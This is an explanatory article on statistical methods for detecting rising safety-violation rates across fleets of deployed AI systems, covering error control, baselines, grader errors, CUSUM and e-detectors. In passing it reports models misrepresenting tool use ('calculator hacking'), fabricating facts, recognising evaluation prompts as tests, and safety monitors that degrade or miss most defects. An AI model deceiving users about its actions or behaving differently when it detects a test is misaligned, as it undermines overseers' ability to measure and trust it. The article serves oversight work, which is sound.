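# Monitoring safety metrics across many deployed AI systems with family-wise error control

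## Why many AI systems are hard to watch at once

Organisations that run AI systems often keep measuring how they behave after release. A company with a language model behind a customer-service assistant, a coding tool and a tutoring app might sample conversations from each every day, count how many break a rule, and watch for a rise in the count. The methods come largely from industrial quality control and econometrics, where people have long tracked measurements over time to detect changes in a process. Watching dozens of systems is harder than watching one because dozens of daily tests regularly produce false alarms, and a small deterioration common to every system can go unnoticed when each is tested separately. Family-wise error control limits the chance of even one false alarm across a set of tests.

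### From conversations to a series

A deployment is one AI system in one working setting, including its model, instructions, filters, tools and users. A safety metric is a number that summarises some aspect of the system's behaviour. The simplest is a violation rate, the share of sampled conversations in which the system breaks a stated rule. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports such rates for five OpenAI models in 19 categories, from self-harm content to lying about tools. Its production estimates use roughly 200,000 conversations or more per model.

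The successive values of one metric for one deployment form a series, which statisticians often call a "stream". *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily series at Pinterest that tracks the share of views that went to content violating a policy. A language model labels each day's sample, and the software pages an on-call employee when the weekly shift exceeds a preset size. Pinterest's metric covers what users post, but the same construction applies directly to what an AI system writes.

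To decide whether a series has moved, an operator needs a record of normal behaviour. This record comes from the baseline period, an initial stretch of data in which the operator assumes nothing changed. A changepoint is the time at which the distribution behind the series changes. The cause may be something other than the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists prompts, user populations, retrieval sources, tools and refusal policies among the things that can shift after deployment. An alarm before any changepoint is a false alarm, and the time from a changepoint to the alarm that follows it is the detection delay. A more sensitive test shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

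These ideas are easy to define, but there is no settled way to apply them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on practitioners' views from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, and detecting degradation and drift as a barrier.

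### Forty deployments, tested every day

Suppose an organisation runs 40 deployments, samples 1,000 conversations a day from each, and knows that the normal violation rate is 1%. On a normal day it expects 10 violations per deployment. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so anything between 5 and 15 is unremarkable. Suppose the organisation therefore raises an alarm whenever a deployment has 16 or more violations in a day. A deployment whose rate is still 1% has just under a 5% chance of reaching that count, so the rule is a conventional 5% test. It is good at detecting a large failure in a single deployment. If one deployment's rate doubles to 2%, the rule has about an 85% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

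Running the test on all 40 deployments produces an average of two false alarms a day (40 × 0.05). If the deployments fluctuate independently, the chance of no false alarms on a given day is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the chance of at least one is 87%. If they tend to fluctuate together, false alarms bunch on fewer days, but the average is still two a day.

Forty series is a modest number. Tracking every model-category pair for the five models and 19 categories in Sheahan and Carroll's work would make 95 series, and 95 independent tests give at least one false alarm on 99% of days. Pinterest's daily sample also supports breakdowns by viewer country, content age and part of the site, each of which could be tracked separately.

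Repeated testing over time also causes false alarms, even for an organisation with a single deployment. With fresh data each day, a 5% test has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, 79% within 30 days and 99% within 90. Testing all the data accumulated so far doesn't solve the problem, even though a long-run average settles down. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that a test meant for one look at a fixed data set will eventually signal a nonexistent break, with probability one, if an analyst repeats it whenever new data arrive. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of random fluctuations, divided by its standard deviation, makes larger and larger excursions as the data grow. These excursions grow extremely slowly, but they eventually cross any fixed limit.

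Some tests for single series allow for repeated testing. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) observe in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England working paper, that these tests are not very successful at finding breaks because they have to be conservative.

Monitoring many series at once can make a false alarm very likely if the thresholds allow for the length of monitoring but not for the number of series. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) simulates 100 series over 400 time steps, with no change in any of them. With such thresholds, 97% of runs produced at least one false declaration. Requiring a hundred times as much evidence from each series reduced this to 3%, but it also slowed detection. When 10 of the 100 series did change, the stricter rule took an average of 104 observations after the change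 to have 80% of those 10 declared at the same time, compared with 61 for the looser rule.

### Ways of counting false alarms

Statisticians measure error across a set of series in several ways. The table applies the main ones to the 40 deployments and their daily 5% tests.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | Probability of declaring at least one unchanged series changed | 87% on a day when nothing has changed |
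| Per-family error rate (PFER) | Expected number of unchanged series among those declared | 40 × 0.05 = 2 on such a day |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected share of declared series that have not changed | About 12% if ten deployments have changed badly enough to be sure of an alarm and thirty have not changed |
| Average run length (ARL) | Expected time to the first false alarm when nothing ever changes | 20 days for one deployment, about 1.15 days for all 40 |

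The PFER is never smaller than the FWER, because a day with three false alarms counts as three towards the PFER but only one towards the FWER. A rule that keeps the PFER at 0.05 therefore also keeps the FWER at or below 5%. The FWER suits an organisation for which every alarm is disruptive, for example because it takes a product offline. The FDR suits one that investigates many alarms and can accept that some investigations will find nothing. When nothing has changed, however, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the FWER.

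The first three measures also need a stated date or period. An FWER of 87% for one day rises to nearly 100% over a week of daily tests. The ARL doesn't need a stated period because it is itself a measure of time, but it covers only the first false alarm in a fleet where nothing changes. It doesn't measure how many series are misclassified in a later report.

### A small rise everywhere

The obvious way to reduce two false alarms a day is to require more evidence from each series. Raising the organisation's limit from 16 violations to 22, for example, brings the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 3%. Suppose the violation rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.1% in every deployment.

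Each deployment now averages 11 violations a day instead of 10, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, so an analyst who looked at any one chart would call it normal. Under the new limit, the whole fleet produces an alarm on about one day in twelve, and that alarm will usually point to a single deployment, with no sign that the other 39 have the same problem. The old limit would have been little better. Each deployment's daily chance of reaching 16 violations rises from just under 5% to about 9%, so the fleet typically produces three or four alarms a day instead of two, but a healthy fleet also produces four or more on one day in eight.

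Pooling the same data across the fleet makes the rise easier to detect. The fleet's daily sample is 40,000 conversations, with 400 expected violations and a standard deviation of about 20, so a rise to 440 is two standard deviations in one day. Over a week, the total would be 3,080 instead of the expected 2,800, more than five standard deviations above normal. A single deployment would take 40 days to provide as much evidence as the fleet does in one. The total harm can be large even though the change in each system is small. If every deployment handles a million conversations a day, the rise means 40,000 additional violations daily.

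This arithmetic somewhat overstates the advantage of the pooled total because it assumes an exactly known baseline and independent deployments. A news event can change what users ask everywhere at once, which widens the normal range of the total. The underlying idea still has some support outside AI. Groen and colleagues studied series that "co-break", meaning they change at about the same time. They monitored UK retail price inflation from 2001 using about 80 of its components. Methods for single series would have found no break in the overall index, while their joint method indicated a possible one in 2005. They call the evidence for that break less than overwhelming, and in their simulations the advantage of joint monitoring depended on enough series breaking together.

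### Why deployments decline together

Deployments usually have parts in common, including the model itself, so a small simultaneous rise in all 40 could have a shared cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when one model underlies many applications, its faults can spread to all of them, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

AI systems can also share filters. OpenAI states in the system card for its GPT-Live voice models that the monitoring, review and enforcement infrastructure for its text models covers the voice models too. A filter can lose accuracy when the model it monitors changes, even if the filter itself stays the same. Activation monitors are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals to flag problems such as harmful requests. Developers train them once, on the original model, and may then compress or fine-tune that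 model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined four such monitors on two models under 12 update conditions, and found that information available before an update helps predict how much a monitor will degrade. An organisation that updates a shared model could weaken the same filter in every product that relies on it.

The least visible part that AI systems share is the serving stack, the software that runs the model and returns its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held model weights and settings fixed and changed only this software. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's score on a mathematics benchmark changed by up to 16.6 percentage points, and its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safety training) changed by 8.9 points. Qwen3 4B's score on the same benchmark changed by less than 0.4 points. So a software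 change might degrade models on the same stack by different amounts.

Shared serving software can also have real but tiny effects on safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching, or processing several requests together, changes a model's decision to refuse. Automated scoring of three small models suggested that safety results changed in 0.51% of cases, but manual review found that most of these were scoring errors and lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. If every such change turned a refusal into a violation, and if ordinary traffic resembled the test prompts, batching would add 1.6 violations to a daily sample of 1,000, far too few to stand out in one deployment. Neither condition is likely to hold. In Kadadekar's larger comparison of 15 models, changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards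 compliance by 159 to 81, so the results don't show that batching makes fleets less safe.

### Knowing that something changed, and knowing what

The pooled total of 3,080 violations justifies a global alarm, which is a declaration that at least one series has changed. Identification is the further step of declaring which series have changed. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a similar division in research on multiple series. Some methods combine information across series to look for changepoints common to all or some of them, and others try to find the changed series while limiting errors such as false discoveries.

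Identifying which deployment has changed inherently takes longer than detecting a change somewhere in the fleet. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the two tasks on 50 simulated series, of which either 5 or 25 changed. Global methods, which look for a change anywhere in the group, usually raised an alarm sooner because they could combine moderate evidence from many series. Their advantage was greatest when many series had changed. When the series are independent and any of them might have stayed normal, an analyst needs sufficient evidence from a particular series to declare that it has changed. After the week in which the fleet's total rose by more than five standard deviations, the typical deployment has 77 violations against an expected 70, less than one standard deviation above its normal level. The organisation therefore has good grounds to say that its fleet has worsened, but almost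 none to name a particular deployment.

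## Choosing the metrics and recording a baseline

A concern such as "the assistant lies about its tools" is too vague to measure. To track it over time, an organisation has to define what counts as a violation, which traffic to sample, whether to count replies or whole conversations, who or what grades them, and how often to compute the rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). One of them, "calculator hacking", covers replies in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. For each category, a language model with a fixed prompt reads a sampled conversation and labels only the last reply.

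The unit counted and the category of violation both affect what a metric can show. Pinterest counts views rather than posts, so one violation seen by a million people counts for more than a thousand that nobody opened. An operator who counts conversations gives a chat with one bad reply the same weight as a chat with twenty. The category matters even more because rates differ widely. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 322 replies per 100,000 with fabricated facts, 35 with calculator hacking and 4 with unsafe assistance on self-harm. Each of the forty deployments in the earlier example has a violation rate of 1%, so 1,000 conversations a day yield 10 expected violations. At the rate for calculator hacking, 10 expected violations would require more than 28,000 replies.

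### Three sources of data

| | Graded samples of real traffic | Fixed test prompts on a schedule | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually under a day | Minutes to hours after each run | Until a user notices and complains |
| Noise | Chance in sampling, grader mistakes, shifts in what users ask | Randomness in the answers, grader mistakes | Shifts in who reports and how easily they can |
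| Cost | Grading thousands of conversations a day | Often a few hundred requests per run, plus writing the prompts | Little to collect, but staff must check them |
| Cannot see | Excluded traffic, and harms that the conversation doesn't reveal | Behaviour that the prompts don't trigger, or that changes when the model recognises a test | Harms that users don't notice or don't mind |

Samples of real traffic come closest to what users experience, and language-model graders have made daily sampling affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that, compared with human review, these graders cut labelling time at Pinterest by a factor of about 15 and costs by a factor of more than 10. Sample size still limits how small a change the metric can detect. The paper's planning formula gives the smallest change that a comparison of two successive weeks has an 80% chance of detecting with a 5% test: 2.8 × √(2/7)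 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one day's estimated rate. For one of the forty deployments, σ is 0.31 percentage points, so the smallest detectable change is 0.47 points. The comparison would usually catch a rise from 1.0% to about 1.5%, but not one to 1.1%. This is a best case because the formula treats the days as independent. Pinterest can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, partly because its software samples likely violations more often and then gives them less weight in the estimate.

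A sample also covers only traffic the organisation allows itself to read. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files. A decline confined to any of these would not have appeared in their rates.

Fixed test prompts are fast and cheap to run, and they remove one source of noise because the questions never change. Their main weakness is that models can distinguish them from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary traffic, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently in the tests. But fixed prompts were also poor guides to changes in real traffic. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among 13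 cases in which a real violation rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between model versions, results on those prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7.

Replaying real conversations did better, with 12 of the 13. The operator takes a past conversation up to the user's last message and has the new model write the next reply. In these replays, signs that the model suspected a test were nearly as rare as in live use. An organisation could run these replays on a schedule instead of using invented prompts. However, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service.

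User reports can reveal problems for which nobody has written a category, but they are a weak measure to track over time. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between measured violation rates and confirmed reports, and noted that users don't report harmful content they were looking for. Still, reports can be the only evidence when nothing in the conversation shows the harm, as with plausible but wrong medical advice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews fields where outcomes are known only later. Banks learn of card fraud days or weeks afterward, when customers complain, and hospitals may wait months or years for an outcome. Solozobov tested substitute signals on about 590,000 card transactions. The signals detected every simulated shift in the kind of transaction arriving, but missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the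 transactions themselves looked the same.

For most organisations the graded sample is the best main series. Scheduled prompts can run alongside it to catch sudden changes in the system within hours.

### How grading errors distort a rare rate

Suppose that 1.0% of conversations truly break a rule. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of true violations, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. Out of 1,000 conversations, it flags 9 of the 10 violations and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. The measured rate is

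0.90 × 1.0% + 0.01 × 99.0% = 1.89%,

and more than half of the flagged conversations are harmless.

Grader errors also make the series less sensitive to real changes. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the measured rate rises only to 2.78%, an increase of less than 50%. False flags also raise the standard deviation of the daily count from 3.1 to 4.3. As a result, detecting a small rise takes about 2.4 times as many conversations as it would with a perfect grader.

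The distortion grows as violations become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. A grader with the error rates in the example would put calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at about 1.03%, of which only 0.03 percentage points would be real. Graders can also miss most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in commercial use that caught about a fifth of known defect patterns and in one case flagged nothing, so a steady reading of zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate.

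A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, reverses the arithmetic. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for language-model graders, it amounts to

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here that is (1.89% − 1%) ÷ 0.89, or 1.0%. The accuracy of this result depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. If people check 500 harmless conversations to estimate the false-positive rate, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so the corrected violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 2%.

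An operator looking for changes may not need the correction. If the error rates are fixed, the correction scales the signal and the noise equally, so it makes a rise no easier to detect. Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, as it would in this example, or when the grader's bias is close to the size of change Pinterest wants to detect.

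All this assumes that a change in the model doesn't affect the grader's accuracy, but it may. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. Specificity is the share of negative cases that a grader labels correctly. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's correction for both could give a confident estimate of the difference between them that has the wrong sign. An organisation should therefore have people recheck a sample of grades after every model update, and should pin the grader's version, since a change in a shared grader can move every series at once.

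Software can confirm some violations without a grader, for instance by checking whether an agent opened a forbidden file. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses these confirmed violations as a lower bound. It adds violations flagged by an over-sensitive grader and gives a corrected total separately.

### How long a baseline has to be

An error in the baseline affects every later test that uses it. Ignoring grading errors, two weeks of data from one deployment contain 14,000 conversations and about 140 violations, so the estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.08 points. That is nearly as large as the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% that the fleet-wide total could reveal in a week. If the estimate is one standard error too low, at 0.92%, the 5% rule sets the limit at 15 violations instead of 16, and the deployment produces a false alarm about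 every 12 days instead of every 20. In a fleet of 40, about six deployments would have baselines at least this far too low, and they would keep producing a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

Engineers have had the same problem in factories. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated baselines make some control charts signal too readily and others too slowly. Tests that accumulate evidence are particularly sensitive to baseline errors, because even a small error is added to the total every day. For the CUSUM, one such test, *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that these errors substantially affected the time to a false alarm even with 1,000 baseline observations. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*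 (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of baseline measurements for its own version of the CUSUM.

Rare violations need longer baselines. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) simulated counts with a large excess of zeros. In almost all cases the charts needed more than 1,000 baseline observations to perform as designed, and in some even 5,000 were not enough. A short baseline might contain only zeros, which leaves no way to estimate the normal rate. The overall rate for the fleet can be estimated much more precisely than the rate for any one deployment. Two weeks of fleet data include 560,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of just over 0.01 points.

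Larger samples reduce sampling error but not real variation in the traffic. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions caused some of the variation under a single model. A baseline should therefore span several weeks, and its thresholds should account for both sampling error and the variation observed in those weeks.

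A model may not stay in service long enough to provide six weeks of baseline data. The study's window for GPT-5.1 lasted 28 days, and its window for GPT-5.2 opened two days later. It makes more sense to record the baseline for the deployment rather than for each model, and to keep it through a model update, because the update is one of the changes that monitoring should detect.

### When the baseline is already bad

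A baseline is contaminated if something was going wrong while the organisation recorded it. Suppose an unnoticed fault raised one deployment's violation rate from 1% to 3% on 4 of the 14 baseline days. The baseline average is then 1.57%, and the 5% rule sets the limit at 23 violations. If the rate later rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of an alarm on the first day is about 28%, compared with 85% under the correct limit.

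A fault that lasts throughout the baseline is harder to find, because no day looks unusual. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted errors in documents for an AI system that carried out an audit procedure. The system already had defects in how its parts fitted together, and across 220 runs these defects made the runs with planted errors look like the clean ones. The experiment used synthetic documents and a single immature system, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does support fixing known defects before recording the baseline.

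People should also read a sample of the baseline conversations and decide whether the rate is acceptable, because a test for change won't detect a system that was equally unsafe from the start. Alongside the rate, the organisation needs to record the model version, the standing instructions, the grader and its prompt, the sampling rule and the serving software, so that people can later tell which of them changed.

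### Why identical runs differ

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it should always choose the likeliest word, but the output of hosted services still varies, because batching and rounding in the hardware can change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, run through OpenAI's service, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local machine. At temperature 0.7, it was 99% for both. Nicholson compared only the wording, so many of these answers may have meant the same thing.

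Small tests are therefore easy to misread. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every check one day and fail one check the next, and suspected an unannounced change in the service. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and in their other tests identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

The best-known early study of change in hosted models compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found, among other changes, that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The study also included repeat runs of the same questions on the same version, where the answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Newer instruments build on this comparison of a version with itself.

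### Fingerprints of an endpoint

An endpoint is the address through which customers send requests to a hosted model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a system that checks whether the model behind an endpoint still answers as it did before. The system produces a fingerprint by sending a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all, and converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

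The system compares two fingerprints by energy distance. For each prompt, it takes twice the average distance between answers from different fingerprints, then subtracts the average distance between answers within each one. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the system shuffles the answers between the two fingerprints many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. It then accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints, using a method that accounts for repeated testing.

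Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to their own models, taking a fingerprint every hour. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next fingerprint. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. In November 2025, the system detected no changes in the public Kimi K2 endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, triggered a change event. In December a third host, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware when the system flagged a change.

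A fingerprint shows that answers have changed but not whether they have become less safe. The DeepInfra results also show that a constantly varying endpoint has no stable baseline to compare against. Fingerprints cost little to run and are most useful alongside safety metrics, since they can show when a system changed, and a violation rate might take weeks to reflect that change.

### An instrument for drift in disposition

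*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measures safety more directly. Its test has 30 questions on self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require) and 30 on whether the model accepts human oversight, each in six wordings. It also has 35 harmful requests. A second model labels the answers.

Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which 40 model configurations each answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance (40 × 0.05). An organisation can run the same check on its own metrics by splitting a day's sample in half and testing one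 half against the other.

In the test, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than a better grader would. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the instrument could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the safe answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Readings of one unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a reason to run a scheduled test on the same servers each time.

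Kaplan then created drift on purpose by training models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When harmful answers made up three-quarters of the training data, Qwen3.5-9B showed no detectable drift on self-interest as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on good advice. Two deployments of one model with different reasoning settings therefore need separate series.

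An overall score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of behaviour, a model trained entirely on harmful advice showed no clear change in its total score, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. These experiments used two small open models in which Kaplan deliberately induced drift, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial providers' updates.

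### Defining the family of series

The family is the full set of series to which an error guarantee applies. An organisation should list these series, usually as combinations of model, product, region and metric, before looking at any results. Suppose an analyst sees a worrying chart, searches 200 breakdowns of the data and reports the worst. A threshold set for 40 series does not account for the other 160 opportunities to find a bad result by chance.

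Williams and colleagues made such a commitment for GPT-5.4, registering their categories, statistical tests and a measurement window from day 7 to day 21 after release before they inspected the results. They also set a family-wise limit of 5% on misses rather than false alarms. They assumed that at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour could appear and allowed each a 0.5% chance of being too scarce in the sample for their audit to find, so the chance of missing any of the ten was at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, this limit applied to any behaviour that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 conversations, provided the audit found everything that appeared ten times or more in the sample.

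Dividing the family into finer slices reduces power. Suppose the organisation splits each of its 40 deployments into five regions. Each of the 200 new series has 200 conversations a day and 2 expected violations. The 5% rule now sets the limit at 6 violations, and the fleet produces about three false alarms a day instead of two. If a deployment's rate doubles in every region, the chance that at least one region raises an alarm on the first day is about 70%, compared with 85% for the undivided deployment.

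Splitting a deployment by region doesn't help much when the rate doubles in only one region. With a limit of 6 violations, that region has a 21% chance of an alarm each day, compared with 15% for the undivided deployment. Raising the regional limit to 7, which brings the fleet below one false alarm a day, reduces the 21% to 11%. Splitting helps when a failure is both severe and local. If one region's rate rises fivefold, the region has an 88% chance of an alarm under the higher limit, compared with 72% for the undivided deployment.

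A separate series is therefore worth monitoring where a fault could plausibly affect only one slice, such as a region with its own filter or language, or where the organisation would respond differently. Other breakdowns can wait until after an alarm. Dobi and colleagues store the details needed for such breakdowns with every sampled item, so analysts can examine a suspicious rise without drawing a new sample. These breakdowns don't need their own thresholds because they only help explain an alarm that the family's tests have already raised.

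## Testing one series continuously

The limit of 16 violations from the earlier example applies to each day separately. A deployment could record 14 violations every day for a month without triggering an alarm, although its total of 420 would be about seven standard deviations above the expected 300. A continuous test accumulates evidence across days, and its threshold accounts for the operator's daily checks.

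### Weighing one day's count

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one violation rate explains the data than another. Take a deployment with 1,000 graded conversations a day, a normal rate of 1% and a suspected new rate of 2%. If a day's sample contains x violations, the ratio is

L = (0.02/0.01)ˣ × (0.98/0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ.

Each violation doubles the ratio, and each harmless conversation lowers it by about 1%. The two effects balance at between 14 and 15 violations a day. A normal day, with 10 violations, gives a ratio of 0.044, which is evidence against a change, while a day with 20 gives a ratio of about 50.

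Ratios from separate days multiply, so their natural logarithms add. On average, the log evidence grows by 3.9 a day if the rate is 2% and falls by 3.1 a day if it is still 1%.

### When the starting date is unknown

An operator who knew when a change might have begun could multiply the ratios from that day onward. Multiplying from the first day of monitoring works badly if the change comes late. After 200 normal days, the log evidence has fallen by about 624. The violation rate would then have to stay doubled for 160 days before the product gave convincing evidence of a change.

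Two classical statistics solve this problem by considering every possible starting date. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) statistic followed in the 1960s. Both start at zero, and each needs only its previous value and the new day's ratio:

CUSUM today = L × (yesterday's CUSUM or 1, whichever is larger)

SR today = L × (yesterday's SR + 1)

The CUSUM discards past evidence whenever it falls below 1, because a change starting today would then explain the data better than one starting earlier. Its value is the largest product of ratios over all possible starting dates. The SR statistic sums those products, and the "+ 1" adds today as a possible starting date. In the table, the violation rate doubles on day 3.

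| Day | Violations | Day's ratio | Product since day 1 | CUSUM | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 21 | 101 | 0.20 | 101 | 102 |
| 4 | 17 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 614 | 628 |
| 5 | 24 | 834 | 1,000 | 513,000 | 525,000 |

Two normal days cut the simple product by a factor of about 500 but barely reduced the CUSUM and SR statistics. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) recounts that if the rates before and after the change are both known, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with the same average run length (ARL). The SR statistic comes close to this minimum.

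### A limit that grows with time

Econometricians took a different route. Chu, White and Stinchcombe, whose 1996 paper showed why repeated one-time tests fail, kept a running total with a fixed start and made the limit grow. Their method adds up the differences between new observations and what the baseline predicts. In a common form of the boundary, with m baseline days and k days of monitoring, the total must exceed

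√((m + k) × (5.99 + ln((m + k)/m)))

daily standard deviations in either direction. The logarithm makes the limit grow slightly faster than random fluctuations do, so the chance of ever crossing it without a change stays near 5%. The guarantee is approximate and improves with a longer baseline.

Suppose the example deployment has 14 baseline days and its normal rate is exactly 1%. After 30 days of monitoring, the alarm requires 56 violations more than the expected 300. After a year, it requires 187 more than the expected 3,650. A conventional 5% test that looks at the data once would require an excess of 34 at 30 days or 118 at a year.

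The fixed start makes late changes slow to detect. If the rate doubles on the first day of monitoring, the total crosses the limit in about four days. If it doubles after 200 normal days, the crossing takes about two weeks, because the limit has grown by then. For a rise to 1.1%, the delay increases from about three months to more than six. Econometricians also call this running total a CUSUM, but it lacks the restarts in Page's version.

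### E-values, e-processes and e-detectors

Recent statistical work gives a simpler way to set thresholds, using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if nothing has changed. Without a change, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, since a higher chance would push its expected value above one. The daily likelihood ratio is an e-value because multiplying each count's normal probability by its ratio gives the count's probability under the suspected rate, and these probabilities add up to one.

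An e-process extends this to repeated checks. Its expected value is at most one at any stopping time, meaning a time chosen by any rule that uses only the data so far. The product since day 1 in the table is an e-process. Suppose nothing has changed and an operator raises an alarm when the product first reaches 20. The product is at least 20 at the alarm, but its expected value at the stopping time is still at most one, so the probability of ever raising the alarm is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds over the entire future, however often the operator checks.

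An e-detector has a looser limit. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. The SR statistic meets this condition because each day adds one new e-process, whose expected value is at most one. The CUSUM meets it too because it never exceeds the SR statistic. If an operator raises an alarm when an e-detector first reaches a threshold b, the e-detector's value at that moment is at least b, so the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed (the ARL) is also at least b.

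An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can use an e-process. An e-detector allows false alarms eventually but keeps them infrequent, and in return it can detect a late change about as quickly as an early one. Shin and colleagues describe a compromise that weights each possible starting date, with the weights adding up to at most one. This gives an e-process that can still respond to late changes, but its delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

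These guarantees hold even if the days are not independent, as long as each day's ratio has an expected value of at most one given everything that happened before. This matters for language models because, as Xie argues, users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later conversations, so successive interactions are rarely independent.

### One deployment for one year

Suppose the organisation wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm from this deployment during a year. The ARL alone can't ensure that. A rule with an even chance of a false alarm on the first day could still have an ARL of 20 years if its other alarms came late enough. E-detectors rule this out. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the probability of a false alarm by day t is at most t/b. With t = 365 and a 5% budget, the threshold is

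b = 365/0.05 = 7,300.

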